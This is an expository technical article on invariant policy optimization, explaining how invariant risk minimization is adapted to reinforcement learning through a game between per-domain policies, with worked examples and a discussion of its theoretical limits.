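# Invariant policy optimization: invariant risk minimization applied to reinforcement learning

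## Why trained agents fail on new levels, and the idea of invariance across domains

Invariant policy optimization (IPO) is a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) introduced it at Princeton University in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, published at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in 2021. The method trains an agent on several groups of tasks at once and looks for one way of acting that is optimal in every group. This is meant to make the agent's behavior depend on what makes an action succeed, not on things that merely accompanied success during training. The idea comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM), a principle for learning from labeled examples (supervised learning).

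"IPO" also refers to unrelated methods for tuning language models on preferences. These include identity preference optimization, described in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), and the method in *IPO* (2025), which derives its preference signals from a language model's own likelihoods.

### A robot, a key and a door

Sonar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small task. A simulated robot on a grid has to fetch a key, open a door with it and walk to a goal in the next room. It receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, and the reward is larger the sooner it gets there. All keys in training are red or green. In the test, the key is grey and the rest of the task is unchanged, yet a policy from standard training does clearly worse.

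At every time step the agent receives an *observation*. In MiniGrid, the software library that provides the grid, an observation is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 numbers. Each of 25 squares around the agent has one number for the type of object, one for its color and one for its state, such as open or closed. The color codes are arbitrary, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5. Sonar and colleagues chose grey for the test because its code is furthest from the other two.

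The *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities for the possible actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode, or one attempt at the task, though many versions count later rewards for less. Training changes the network's weights to increase the expected return.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the algorithm that serves as the usual baseline, proximal policy optimization (PPO). It alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and making several passes over that experience to improve the policy. For each action it estimates an advantage $\hat{A}$, which is how much better the action turned out than one would expect in that situation. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. Several passes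 over the same batch can push the policy much too far, however, so PPO tracks the ratio $r$ between an action's new and old probability and maximizes

$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good action from 0.30 increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.36. On seven simulated robot tasks, the clipped objective averaged 0.82 and the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

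Every term in that objective comes from the training levels. The agent can therefore learn to rely on anything in its observations that helps raise the return on those levels, whether or not it would help on other levels.

### Levels, domains and spurious features

A *level* is one concrete configuration of a task, with a specific layout and specific positions for the key and door. A *domain* is a group of levels that share one setting of some factor. In the running example the factor is key color, so the red-key levels form one domain and the green-key levels another. Sonar and colleagues use "environment" to mean a level, while work on IRM uses it to mean a domain.

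Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such collections of levels with a contextual Markov decision process. A *context*, which may be a random seed, an identifier or a list of parameters, stays fixed during an episode and settles everything about the level except the set of available actions. Training uses one set of contexts and testing another. If the agent gets no further training and no data from the test levels beforehand, the problem is one of *zero-shot generalization*. Researchers often report the generalization gap,

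$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi,\ \text{training levels}) - R(\pi,\ \text{test levels}),$$

where $R$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$. A small gap can mislead, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both sides. Kirk and colleagues therefore want the test return first, with the gap as an extra.

If the test levels come from the same distribution as the training levels (new layouts, still red and green keys), more training levels can close the gap between training and test performance, much as more data helps in supervised learning. But if the test levels have grey keys, adding more levels with red and green keys never shows the agent a grey one. Kirk and colleagues use the term domain generalization for this case, in which training and test levels come from different distributions, and IPO addresses it. Sonar and colleagues aim for a high expected return in whichever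 domain the policy does worst, including domains absent from training. They concede that this may be impossible without some assumption about how the new domains relate to the old ones.

A *spurious feature* is a part of the observation that correlates with good actions in training but does not make them good. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term observational overfitting for cases where a policy depends on such features while the underlying dynamics stay the same. They proved that gradient descent from a random Gaussian starting point must leave a generalization gap in a one-step linear control problem, so careless tuning is not the only cause of such gaps.

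The agent may fail with the grey key because its network also uses the key's color. The object-type number is enough to recognize a key, but the network mixes all 75 inputs, including the color number, through its weights. A weight on color does no harm in training, where the color number at the key's square is always 0 or 1 and the rest of the network can adjust to those two values. In the test the color number is 5, so that weight contributes five times as much as it did for a green key.

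### Direct causes stay put

To separate the features that matter from those that tag along, Sonar and colleagues turn to the theory of causation. A *structural causal model* gives each variable $x_j$ an assignment,

$$x_j \leftarrow f_j(\mathrm{Pa}(x_j),\ \eta_j),$$

in which a function $f_j$ computes the variable from its *parents* $\mathrm{Pa}(x_j)$, also known as its direct causes, and from random noise $\eta_j$. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the model into a graph, which must contain no loops. An *intervention* replaces one or more assignments from outside and leaves the others alone. For the key task, a simplified graph looks like this:

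```
key color ──► observation ──► action ──► reward
                   ▲                       ▲
                   └─ robot/goal position ─┘
```

The reward has two direct causes, the action and the position of the robot and goal. Painting the key grey is an intervention on key color. It changes the observation and may change the action, but the probability of a reward *given the action and the position* stays the same. The probability of a reward given only the color number can change, because it depends on what the policy does when it observes that number.

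According to the *modularity principle*, the probability of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same under every intervention that doesn't change how the outcome is generated from those causes. Sonar and colleagues state this as an equivalence, so that if the probability of the outcome given some set of variables stays the same under all such interventions, that set must be the set of direct causes.

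In practice nobody observes all interventions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used the principle to build a statistical method that takes this into account. Given data from several experimental settings, they test which sets of variables predict the target in the same way in every setting. The full set of direct causes passes, provided that no intervention acts on the target itself. A set that omits a direct cause, or replaces one with an indirect cause, may fail. But other sets can also pass if the settings differ too little. If the settings are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every set passes. Their method therefore keeps only the variables that all the passing sets have in common. Invariance over a handful of domains is not enough to identify the direct causes, which is also a weakness of IPO.

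### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted to use the same idea on images. The approach of Peters and colleagues is awkward there because single pixels do not cause one another in any useful sense, and the computation needed to search through sets of variables grows exponentially with the number of variables. Arjovsky and colleagues instead learn a *representation* $\Phi$, a function that turns the raw input into features, and seek invariance at the level of those features.

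"Invariant Risk Minimization" starts with the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. If the two collections are mixed, green grass looks like a good sign of a cow. Comparing them separately shows that the strength of the link varies between countries, which indicates that it is spurious.

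They also work through a numerical example. Let $X_1$ be noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let the target $Y$ be $X_1$ plus fresh noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. $X_1$ is then a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect. The two training domains have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares fit of $Y$ on both variables gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. $X_2$ gets nearly all the weight because it also includes the noise in $Y$. A fit on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both domains. It predicts less accurately in training, but it is the only predictor in the example whose error stays bounded however far an outside intervention shifts $X_2$.

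The IRM objective turns this into an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w}\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

Here $R^e$ is the prediction error in domain $e$, not the return that $R$ denotes in reinforcement learning, and $w$ is a predictor that takes the features as input. The outer problem is to minimize the total error, and the constraint for each domain requires $w$ to be the best possible predictor on those features in that domain. If $\Phi$ keeps both variables of the example, no single $w$ can satisfy both constraints because the best weights differ between the domains, but once $\Phi$ drops $X_2$, a weight of 1 on the remaining variable satisfies both. IPO keeps this structure but replaces the error with return and $w$ with an action-predictor.

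Each constraint contains its own optimization problem, which makes the full problem hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the scalar 1 and adds to each domain's error the penalty $\lambda\,\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\|^2$, the squared gradient of that error with respect to $w$, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the error in that domain. A larger $\lambda$ gives invariance more weight relative to accuracy.

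Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits colored red or green. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in every domain. Its color agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. Color therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but a model that relies on it will get most test images wrong.

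The key task resembles Colored MNIST, but all keys within a training domain have the same color. In Colored MNIST, the link between color and label has a different strength in each training domain, and the constraints respond to that difference. In the key task, a policy could handle the codes for red and green (0 and 1) correctly, do anything at the code for grey (5), and still be optimal in both training domains. Strictly speaking, then, invariance across red and green does not exclude such a policy. If IPO copes better with grey keys, part of the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the network or in the course of training.

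The choice of domains also matters. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so a spurious correlation is equally strong in both and looks invariant. Splitting by an arbitrary variable makes the groups differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one is looking for.

### Procgen

That warning applies directly to Procgen, a common benchmark for generalization to new levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built it at OpenAI from 16 video games (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The levels are procedurally generated, meaning they are created automatically according to rules instead of each being designed by hand (*DiscoGen*, 2026). The policy receives a 64 × 64 pixel color image and chooses among 15 actions. It trains on a finite set of levels, 500 at the hard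 setting or 200 at the easy one, and is tested on the full distribution of levels, nearly all of them new to the agent. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets in almost every game, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

Researchers still use the 200-level protocol, for example in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026), which also reports that many methods for removing information from a policy's input are unreliable in zero-shot transfer. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) also measures the return of a policy that picks actions at random on the same levels, a check that takes minutes but that hardly anyone makes. In the game Heist, after a fairly short PPO run of 8 million steps, the trained policies averaged 2.88 on unseen levels and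 random play averaged 3.15, a difference within the noise. Longer runs of 25 million steps raised the return on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but did not improve it on unseen levels.

Procgen is awkward for a method like IPO because its standard protocol doesn't label levels by domain. Each level is specified by a seed, and the training seeds are a uniform random sample from the same distribution as the test seeds. Anyone applying IPO would first have to group the levels into domains, and a random split would not work.

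## The method: one policy that is best in every training domain

Suppose the training levels already carry domain labels, such as "red key" and "green key". Sonar and colleagues treat each domain $d$ as a separate decision process, with its own rules for how the state changes after an action, what the agent observes in a given state and what reward it gets. Each domain also has its own distribution $\mathcal{D}^d$ over levels, but all domains share one set of actions and one observation format. In the key task, only the observation rule differs between domains.

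If $R_e(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $e$, the return in a domain is the average over its levels. The worst-case goal is then to maximize

$$R^{\text{all}}(\pi)=\min_{d\in D_{\text{all}}}R^d(\pi),\qquad R^d(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathcal{D}^d}\big[R_e(\pi)\big].$$

Because $D_{\text{all}}$ includes unseen domains, nobody can compute this minimum during training. One substitute is the minimum over the training domains. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, object that this robust training assumes the test data are a mixture of the training domains. A level with a grey key is not a mixture of levels with red and green keys. When they trained a classifier for the worst training domain of Colored MNIST, it got only 15% of the test images right, while guessing would get about half. IPO replaces the minimum with a constraint.

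### The objective

IPO keeps the representation $\Phi$ from IRM and adds an *action-predictor* $\pi$, which turns the features into an action. The full policy is $\pi\circ\Phi$. With $n_d$ training domains, the problem is

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\pi}\ \sum_{d=1}^{n_d}R^d(\pi\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}R^d(\bar\pi\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } d=1,\dots,n_d.$$

The constraints work as in IRM, except that they use return instead of error. A pair of $\Phi$ and $\pi$ that meets all of them is an *invariant policy*.

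The constraints alone would not be enough, because a representation that turns every observation into the same number can meet them. The best way to act blindly may be the same in every domain, but a blind agent would hardly ever reach the goal. The sum rules this out by favoring representations that keep useful information. In the key task, $\Phi$ could discard the color number and keep the object types and states, and one action-predictor could then fetch red and green keys equally well.

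Sonar and colleagues describe the features that remain as the "causes of successful actions". For this to be true, the domains must differ only in ways that don't change the optimal actions. If green keys jammed the lock and the robot had to take another route, the best action would depend on the key's color. A policy that ignored color would fail in one of the domains, so the objective would favor a representation that keeps color.

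### A game between the domains

A direct search would have to solve $n_d$ reinforcement learning problems for every candidate $\Phi$. Ahuja and colleagues had found a way around this for IRM, which Sonar and colleagues adopted. Each domain gets an action-predictor $\pi^d$ of its own, and the agent acts according to the *averaged policy*

$$\pi^{\text{av}}=\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{d=1}^{n_d}\pi^d.$$

The constraint for domain $d$ now concerns only that domain's contribution to the average:

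$$\pi^d\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi^d}\ R^d\Big(\frac{1}{n_d}\Big[\bar\pi^d+\sum_{i\neq d}\pi^i\Big]\circ\Phi\Big).$$

These constraints describe a game in which each domain is a player, meaning a set of adjustable weights with an objective. Player $d$ chooses the policy $\pi^d$, and its payoff is the return *of the averaged policy* in domain $d$. For example, the robot follows the average of the "red" and "green" policies even on a level with a red key.

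The game is at a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Under mild assumptions about the class of policies, the averaged policies at the equilibria are exactly the invariant policies, as Ahuja and colleagues proved for classifiers. The game is practical to train because each player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with one objective and no constraints, which PPO can handle.

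### A one-step example

A very small task shows how the game can remove a spurious feature. An episode lasts one step, the state is a number $s$, and the reward for action $a$ is $-(a-s)^2$, so the best action is $a=s$. The agent observes the pair $(s,\,cs)$, with $c=1$ in the first domain and $c=-1$ in the second. A linear policy with weights $(u,v)$ then takes the action

$$a=us+v\,cs=(u+cv)\,s.$$

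This policy is optimal in the first domain if $u+v=1$ and in the second if $u-v=1$. Each condition describes a line of equally good policies. In the first domain, the weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ all produce the same actions. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same ambiguity in linear control over many steps, where a single level allows any split of the weight between the useful components and the distractor. In our two-domain example, the lines cross only at $(1,0)$, the policy that ignores the second feature.

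Both players start with weights $(0,0)$. They take turns, and each makes the smallest change that brings the average onto its own line.

| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Average | Action in domain 1 | Action in domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 moves | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | $s$ | 0 |
| Player 2 moves | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | $s$ | $s$ |

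The nearest point to $(0,0)$ on player 1's line is $(0.5,0.5)$. Player 1 controls only half of the average, so it moves the average there by setting its own weights to $(1,1)$. The agent now acts perfectly in the first domain, but in the second the two features cancel and the action is always 0. Player 2 then moves the average to the nearest point on its own line, which is $(1,0)$. This point is also on player 1's line, so neither player can gain by moving again.

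The players' weights on the second feature are now 1 and −1, which cancel in the average. Neither player's policy would be useful alone. In the first domain, a policy with weights $(1,1)$ would choose the action $2s$, which earns no more than always choosing 0.

The example depends on the players making the smallest possible change. If player 2 had moved the average to $(2,1)$, which is also on its line, player 1 would have had to move again, and the process might never have settled. Gradient ascent makes the smallest change here because the gradient is always perpendicular to the player's line, but it is not guaranteed to do so with a neural network.

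The large difference between the two domains also speeds up convergence. With $c=1$ and $c=0.5$ the lines still cross at $(1,0)$, but they are nearly parallel. After one round the average is $(0.7,0.6)$, and each further round removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

The training domains have to vary every feature that the policy should learn to ignore. Suppose we add a third feature, so that the agent observes $(s,\,s,\,cs)$ in training. The second feature equals the state in both domains, and only the third changes sign. The same procedure now approaches the weights $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. These are optimal in both domains, so the policy is invariant, but half the weight is on a feature that may be spurious. In a new domain where the second feature is $-s$, the agent would always choose 0.

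Ordinary pooled training solves the two-feature task just as well, because $(1,0)$ is the only policy without error in both domains. With three features, gradient descent on the pooled data from the same starting point also ends at $(0.5,0.5,0)$. The example therefore shows how the game works but gives no reason to prefer it to pooled training. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020), in *Linear Regression Games*, found a similar result for linear regression with two domains and $\Phi$ set to the identity. If each domain has a single best set of weights, the game has an equilibrium only when both domains share those weights, for instance when the spurious features carry no information about the target. They expect pooled training to do well in that case too. If IPO has an advantage over pooled training, it must come from something the one-step example lacks, such as longer episodes, nonlinear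 networks or a limited training time.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

Sonar and colleagues turn the game into the following training procedure:

```
 1  for iter = 1, 2, ..., iter_max:
 2      if Fixed-Φ:
 3          Φ ← identity
 4      else:
 5          Φ ← PPO update on the sum of R^d(π_av ∘ Φ) over all d
 6      end if
 7      for i = 1, ..., K:
 8          for d = 1, ..., n_d:
 9              π^d ← PPO update on R^d(π_av ∘ Φ); other π^i stay fixed
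10              π_av ← average of π^1, ..., π^(n_d)
11          end for
12      end for
13  end for
```

Lines 2 to 6 set the representation $\Phi$. In the *Fixed-Phi* version, $\Phi$ is the identity, so the action-predictors receive the raw observation. In the *Variable-Phi* version, line 5 updates $\Phi$ with one iteration of PPO on the summed return, with the averaged policy held fixed. This update optimizes the outer objective, and the players' turns in lines 8 to 11 address the constraints.

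Line 7 repeats the players' turns $K$ times for every update of $\Phi$, so that the action-predictors can get closer to an equilibrium before their input features change again. If $\Phi$ never changes, $K$ only multiplies the number of rounds. Another version of the paper has a shorter algorithm that fixes $\Phi$ from the start and needs neither line 5 nor the inner loop.

The turns are a form of *best-response training*, in which each player in turn improves its own policy while the others stay fixed. In line 9, the averaged policy collects experience on the levels of domain $d$, but the update changes only $\pi^d$. One update is only a step toward the best response, whereas the players in the one-step example moved all the way to it. Other policy-gradient methods would also work. In an actor-critic version, each domain also has a critic, a network that estimates the expected return, and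 PPO updates the critic along with the policy.

Line 10 recomputes the average after every turn, so that the next player responds to the latest policy. The original algorithm of Ahuja and colleagues recomputes it only after all players have moved. The order should matter little with small updates, but it can matter a lot with full best responses. Suppose the one-step task has two identical domains, both with $c=1$. If both players respond to $(0,0)$ at the same time, each sets its weights to $(1,1)$ and the action becomes $2s$. In the next round both correct the error and return to $(0,0)$, and this cycle repeats forever. If they take turns, player 1 solves the task and player 2 doesn't need to change its weights.

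The two algorithms also stop differently. Algorithm 1 runs for a set number of iterations. In the image experiments of Ahuja and colleagues, training accuracy eventually oscillated, and the classifier relied least on color when accuracy was low. They therefore waited for the oscillation to become stable and stopped when accuracy fell below a threshold, which they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. With $\Phi$ fixed to the identity, their game reached 60% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, but this result depends partly on when they stopped training. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

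Sonar and colleagues trained IPO and the PPO baseline for the same number of time steps, 120,000 in the key task and 25 million in a door-opening task. They also used the same PPO settings for both, except that the learning rate was 0.0005 for IPO and 0.001 for the baseline, so their comparisons vary the learning rate as well as the method.

### How the policies are averaged

When the actions are discrete, as in the key task, each domain's network scores every action. IPO averages each action's scores across the networks and applies the *softmax* function, which turns the averages into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

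Averaging the networks' probabilities instead of their scores would give a different policy. Suppose the "red" network gives "pick up" a score of 4 and "move forward" a score of 0, and the "green" network gives them 0 and 2. The separate probabilities of picking up the key are 0.98 and 0.12, which average to 0.55. The averaged scores are 2 and 1, which give a probability of 0.73.

Averaging scores also gives each player more influence than averaging probabilities would. If IPO averaged probabilities, the "green" network alone would contribute half of 0.88, so the averaged policy would move forward with a probability of at least 0.44 whatever the "red" network did. Scores have no upper or lower limit, so one player can always outweigh the other. The equivalence between equilibria and invariant policies relies on this, since a player that couldn't change the average enough might be left with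 a policy that is bad for its domain.

For continuous actions, such as the torques in the door-opening task, each domain's network gives the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution for each action component. IPO averages the means and the standard deviations separately. If one network's mean torque is −1 and the other's is 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent chooses torques close to 0, which are unlikely under either network's own distribution. A player can still move the averaged mean anywhere, but because standard deviations cannot be negative, a player in a two-domain game cannot reduce the averaged standard deviation below half of the other player's.

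In the linear control task, the policy is a matrix that multiplies the observation, and IPO averages the matrices into a single one. Neural networks can't be combined this way, so the agent has to run all $n_d$ networks to choose an action.

### Why the representation can stay fixed

The method is meant to find an invariant representation, yet it works without a separate representation $\Phi$. Sonar and colleagues justify this by splitting the observation into causal features $o_c$ and non-causal features $o_{nc}$, such as color. Suppose that $\Phi$ extracts $o_c$ and $\pi$ acts on it, so that $\pi\circ\Phi$ is an invariant policy. One can then define a new action-predictor $\pi'=\pi\circ\Phi$ that acts on the raw observation. The overall policy is unchanged, but $\pi'$, rather than $\Phi$, now discards $o_{nc}$.

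The argument shows that a suitable $\pi'$ exists, but the constraints also require that, with the identity as representation, $\pi'$ perform at least as well in every training domain as any policy that also uses the non-causal features. It does if those features add no information about the best action. Key color adds none, and neither does the distractor in the linear control task, because the rest of the observation already contains the full state.

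This is not true in the numerical example from "Invariant Risk Minimization", where $X_2$, an effect of the target, improves the prediction in both training domains. If $\Phi$ does not remove $X_2$, the result in *Linear Regression Games* implies that the game has no equilibrium. Something similar could happen to a robot that observes its goal through a noisy sensor and also receives a second clue whose reliability varies between domains. The robot would benefit from using the clue in every training domain, though to a different extent in each.

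To support fixing $\Phi$ to the identity, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the resulting game recovers every invariant predictor that could be obtained with a certain class of invertible representations, from which one can reconstruct the full input. The theorem doesn't cover Sonar and colleagues' example, because a representation that discards color is not invertible.

Sonar and colleagues compared both versions on linear control, where the trained $\Phi$ was a matrix with 200 outputs, and saw no clear benefit from updating it. They used Fixed-Phi in the other two tasks. In that version, IPO does not learn a separate representation and consists only of the game between complete policies.

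### Grouping levels into domains

Someone has to assign the levels to domains before training. In all three of the original tasks, the designer picks a factor that the policy should ignore and groups the levels by that factor. Everything else may vary within a domain, including the positions of the key and door.

| Task | Factor that defines a domain | What the factor changes | Training levels | Test |
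|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control with distractors | The matrix that produces the distractor from the state | Observations | 2 to 10 domains with one random matrix each | A new random matrix |
| Colored keys | Key color | Observations | 48 levels, half with red keys and half with green | Grey keys |
| Door opening | Friction of the door hinge | The door's response to force | 32 levels, split 75/25 between friction 0 and friction 0.1 | Higher friction |

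The distractor task comes from *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, where each level has its own random matrix that depends on the level's identification number. Grouping levels by matrix therefore makes each level a separate domain.

In the door task, one domain has 24 levels and the other has 8. Pooled training that samples all levels equally gives the larger domain three times the weight of the smaller one. IPO weights the domains equally, since each has one player whose policy counts for half of the average. This difference in weighting could make the two methods learn different policies, even without any effect on spurious features.

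Hinge friction also fits the theory less well than the other two factors. The robot observes the position and velocity of its hook and the position of the door handle, but not the friction, so a representation has no friction feature to discard. A door with more friction needs more force, so the optimal torques probably differ slightly between the two domains. The condition that optimal actions stay unchanged can hold at most for the general strategy, such as pulling the handle with the inside of the hook.

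A designer who can name the factor may not need IPO. In the key task, they could delete the color number from the observation. In the distractor task, *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a penalty on the weights that read the distractor would solve the problem trivially. But both remedies require knowing which inputs carry the factor. IPO requires knowing only which levels belong together, which would be an advantage with camera images, where color or lighting affects every pixel, so there is no single input to delete.

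Sonar and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain domains with less manual work. A program could generate new ones, for example by giving the keys many colors. For robots, simulation and the real world could serve as two domains, and IPO would look for a policy that is optimal in both. The second proposal again assumes that the best action is the same in both domains, which is doubtful wherever the simulator's physics is inaccurate.

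## What theory shows about the method

Sonar and colleagues proved no theorems about IPO and left guarantees about new domains to future work. The equivalence between equilibria and invariant policies, which they took from Ahuja and colleagues, holds for policies, with a few reservations. The results on whether an equilibrium exists, and whether training reaches it, do not carry over. A more basic problem is that in the tasks that fit IPO's assumptions best, its ideal solutions are the same as those of pooled training.

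### The equilibrium theorem

For a fixed representation $\Phi$, each player chooses a classifier from a set $\mathcal{H}$. The theorem assumes only that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the sum of any two of its classifiers and every real multiple of each one. Linear classifiers, kernel methods and ensembles with an unlimited number of members satisfy this assumption.

Under this assumption, the average of the players' classifiers at any pure Nash equilibrium is optimal in every training domain. Conversely, any $n_d$ members of $\mathcal{H}$ whose average is optimal in every training domain form a pure Nash equilibrium. "Pure" means that each player chooses one classifier instead of drawing it at random.

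The proof rests on one observation. Suppose the other players' classifiers $w^i$ are fixed, and take any classifier $w'$ in $\mathcal{H}$. Player $d$ can make the average equal to $w'$ by choosing

$$\tilde{w}^d = n_d\,w' - \sum_{i\neq d} w^i,$$

which is in $\mathcal{H}$ by assumption. A single player can therefore move the average to any point of $\mathcal{H}$, whatever the others have chosen. If player $d$ cannot gain, then no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does better in domain $d$ than the current average. At an equilibrium this is true for every player, so the average is optimal in every domain. The same reasoning in reverse gives the converse.

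The proof holds however the error is calculated, even if the error is not convex or continuous. It requires only that the payoff in each domain depend on nothing but the average.

### Which policies the theorem covers

IPO's payoff $R^d(\pi^{\text{av}}\circ\Phi)$ also depends only on the average, so the proof works for returns too, regardless of episode length or how strongly the policy affects which states the agent reaches. Sonar and colleagues are right to claim this theorem for policies, but the conditions on the set of policies need some care.

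Closure under averaging is enough to show that invariant policies lead to equilibria. Showing the converse requires multiplying a policy by $n_d$ and subtracting the other players' policies, which works for action scores and the matrices of linear control but not for probabilities or standard deviations. For example, suppose the best standard deviation for the averaged policy is 0.1 in player 1's domain and 0.5 in player 2's. If player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1, the average is 0.5. This is an equilibrium, because 0.5 is best for player 2 and player 1 cannot go below 0, but the averaged policy is optimal only in player 2's domain. This may seldom matter, since less randomness usually raises the return in every domain.

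Neural networks raise a different difficulty. Networks of a fixed size are not closed under addition, because the sum of two networks is a larger network. Ahuja and colleagues avoid this by allowing ReLU networks (a standard type) of any depth, which can approximate the required functions to any accuracy. They then show that with a loss such as cross-entropy, a small change in the scores causes only a small change in the error. For policies, one would have to show that it also causes only a small change in the return. This looks possible when episodes have a time limit, but one different action leads to different states later, so small errors can add up over the key task's episodes of up to 250 steps. The networks in the experiments have a fixed size, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

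The theorem has a further technical gap when actions are discrete. If the best policy chooses one action with certainty, a softmax can only approach it, because a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite score. Then no policy in the set is optimal and no exact equilibrium exists, so the theorem equates two empty sets. Allowing a small tolerance $\epsilon$ fixes this, since the same proof shows that the averaged policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best return in every domain exactly when no player can gain more than $\epsilon$.

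### Where convexity comes in

The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Ahuja and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists for linear classifiers with bounded weights and a loss that is convex and continuous in those weights. This proof does need convexity, which makes each player's payoff concave so that a classic theorem on concave games applies. If no player's weights lie at the bound, the average is also an invariant predictor. For neural networks with bounded weights, they prove only that there is a mixed equilibrium, in which players draw their networks at random, and the equivalence theorem does not cover mixed equilibria.

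Returns are generally not concave in the policy, even in linear control, where the policy is a single matrix. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers $(x,y)$ and the aim is to bring both to zero. Under one policy the next state is $(4y,0)$, and under another it is $(0,4x)$. Both policies reach $(0,0)$ in two steps. Under their average the next state is $(2y,2x)$, which swaps the two numbers and doubles them at every step, so the cost grows without limit. If the return were concave, the average would do at least as well as the worse of the two policies.

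Without concavity, training can also stop at a suboptimal policy. For example, the robot might have a short and a long route to the goal, with the averaged policy taking the long one in both domains. If a small change to either player's policy makes the robot hesitate between the routes, it lowers the return, so gradient-based training may stay with the long route even though a large change would help. The equivalence theorem concerns the best possible response, so it doesn't apply to such local equilibria. With a convex loss, every local optimum is global, so this problem doesn't arise.

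The policy also determines which data it learns from, because an agent sees only the states its own actions lead to, whereas a classifier is trained on the same images whatever it predicts. A policy can therefore be optimal in a domain regardless of what it would do in states it never reaches there. If a grey key causes one wrong step, the robot may end up in a state where two invariant policies behave quite differently. If the averaged policy hardly ever reaches the goal in the key task, every player also has almost nothing to learn from, even if each could in principle correct the average on its own.

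### Taking turns need not converge

Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that no known method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games of this kind. The oscillations in their image experiments came from two players pushing the weight on color in opposite directions. On a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing, the averaged classifier alternated between about 88% and 75% training accuracy. At 88%, its remaining errors were mostly images with a misleading color. The player for the domain where color agrees with the label 80% of the time then adjusted its weights against color. On its next turn, the player for the 90% domain moved the averaged classifier back toward color.

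The equivalence theorem explains why this doesn't converge. The best classifier for complete images uses color in both domains but gives it more weight where it is more reliable, so no single classifier is optimal in both. The game therefore has no equilibrium when $\Phi$ is set to the identity, and the 60% test accuracy on Colored MNIST cannot come from reaching one. Training $\Phi$ instead of fixing it did not reliably help. Accuracy fell from 60% to 49% on Colored MNIST and rose from 69% to 70% on the clothing images.

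Ahuja and colleagues proved convergence for a simpler case in *Linear Regression Games*, where two players choose the weights of a linear regression. The predictor uses the sum of their weights instead of the average, which changes only the scale. Without limits on the weights, the players' choices either converge immediately or never converge. In the numerical example from "Invariant Risk Minimization", the sum alternates forever between the best weights for the two domains, $(0.09, 0.91)$ and $(0.05, 0.95)$, while the players' own weights move apart by about 0.04 per round.

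The solution in *Linear Regression Games* is to keep every weight between $-w^{\text{sup}}$ and $w^{\text{sup}}$. An equilibrium then always exists. Take a single feature whose best weight is 0.3 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second, with a limit of 1:

| Turn | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Player 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Player 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
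| Player 2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Player 1 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Player 2 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |

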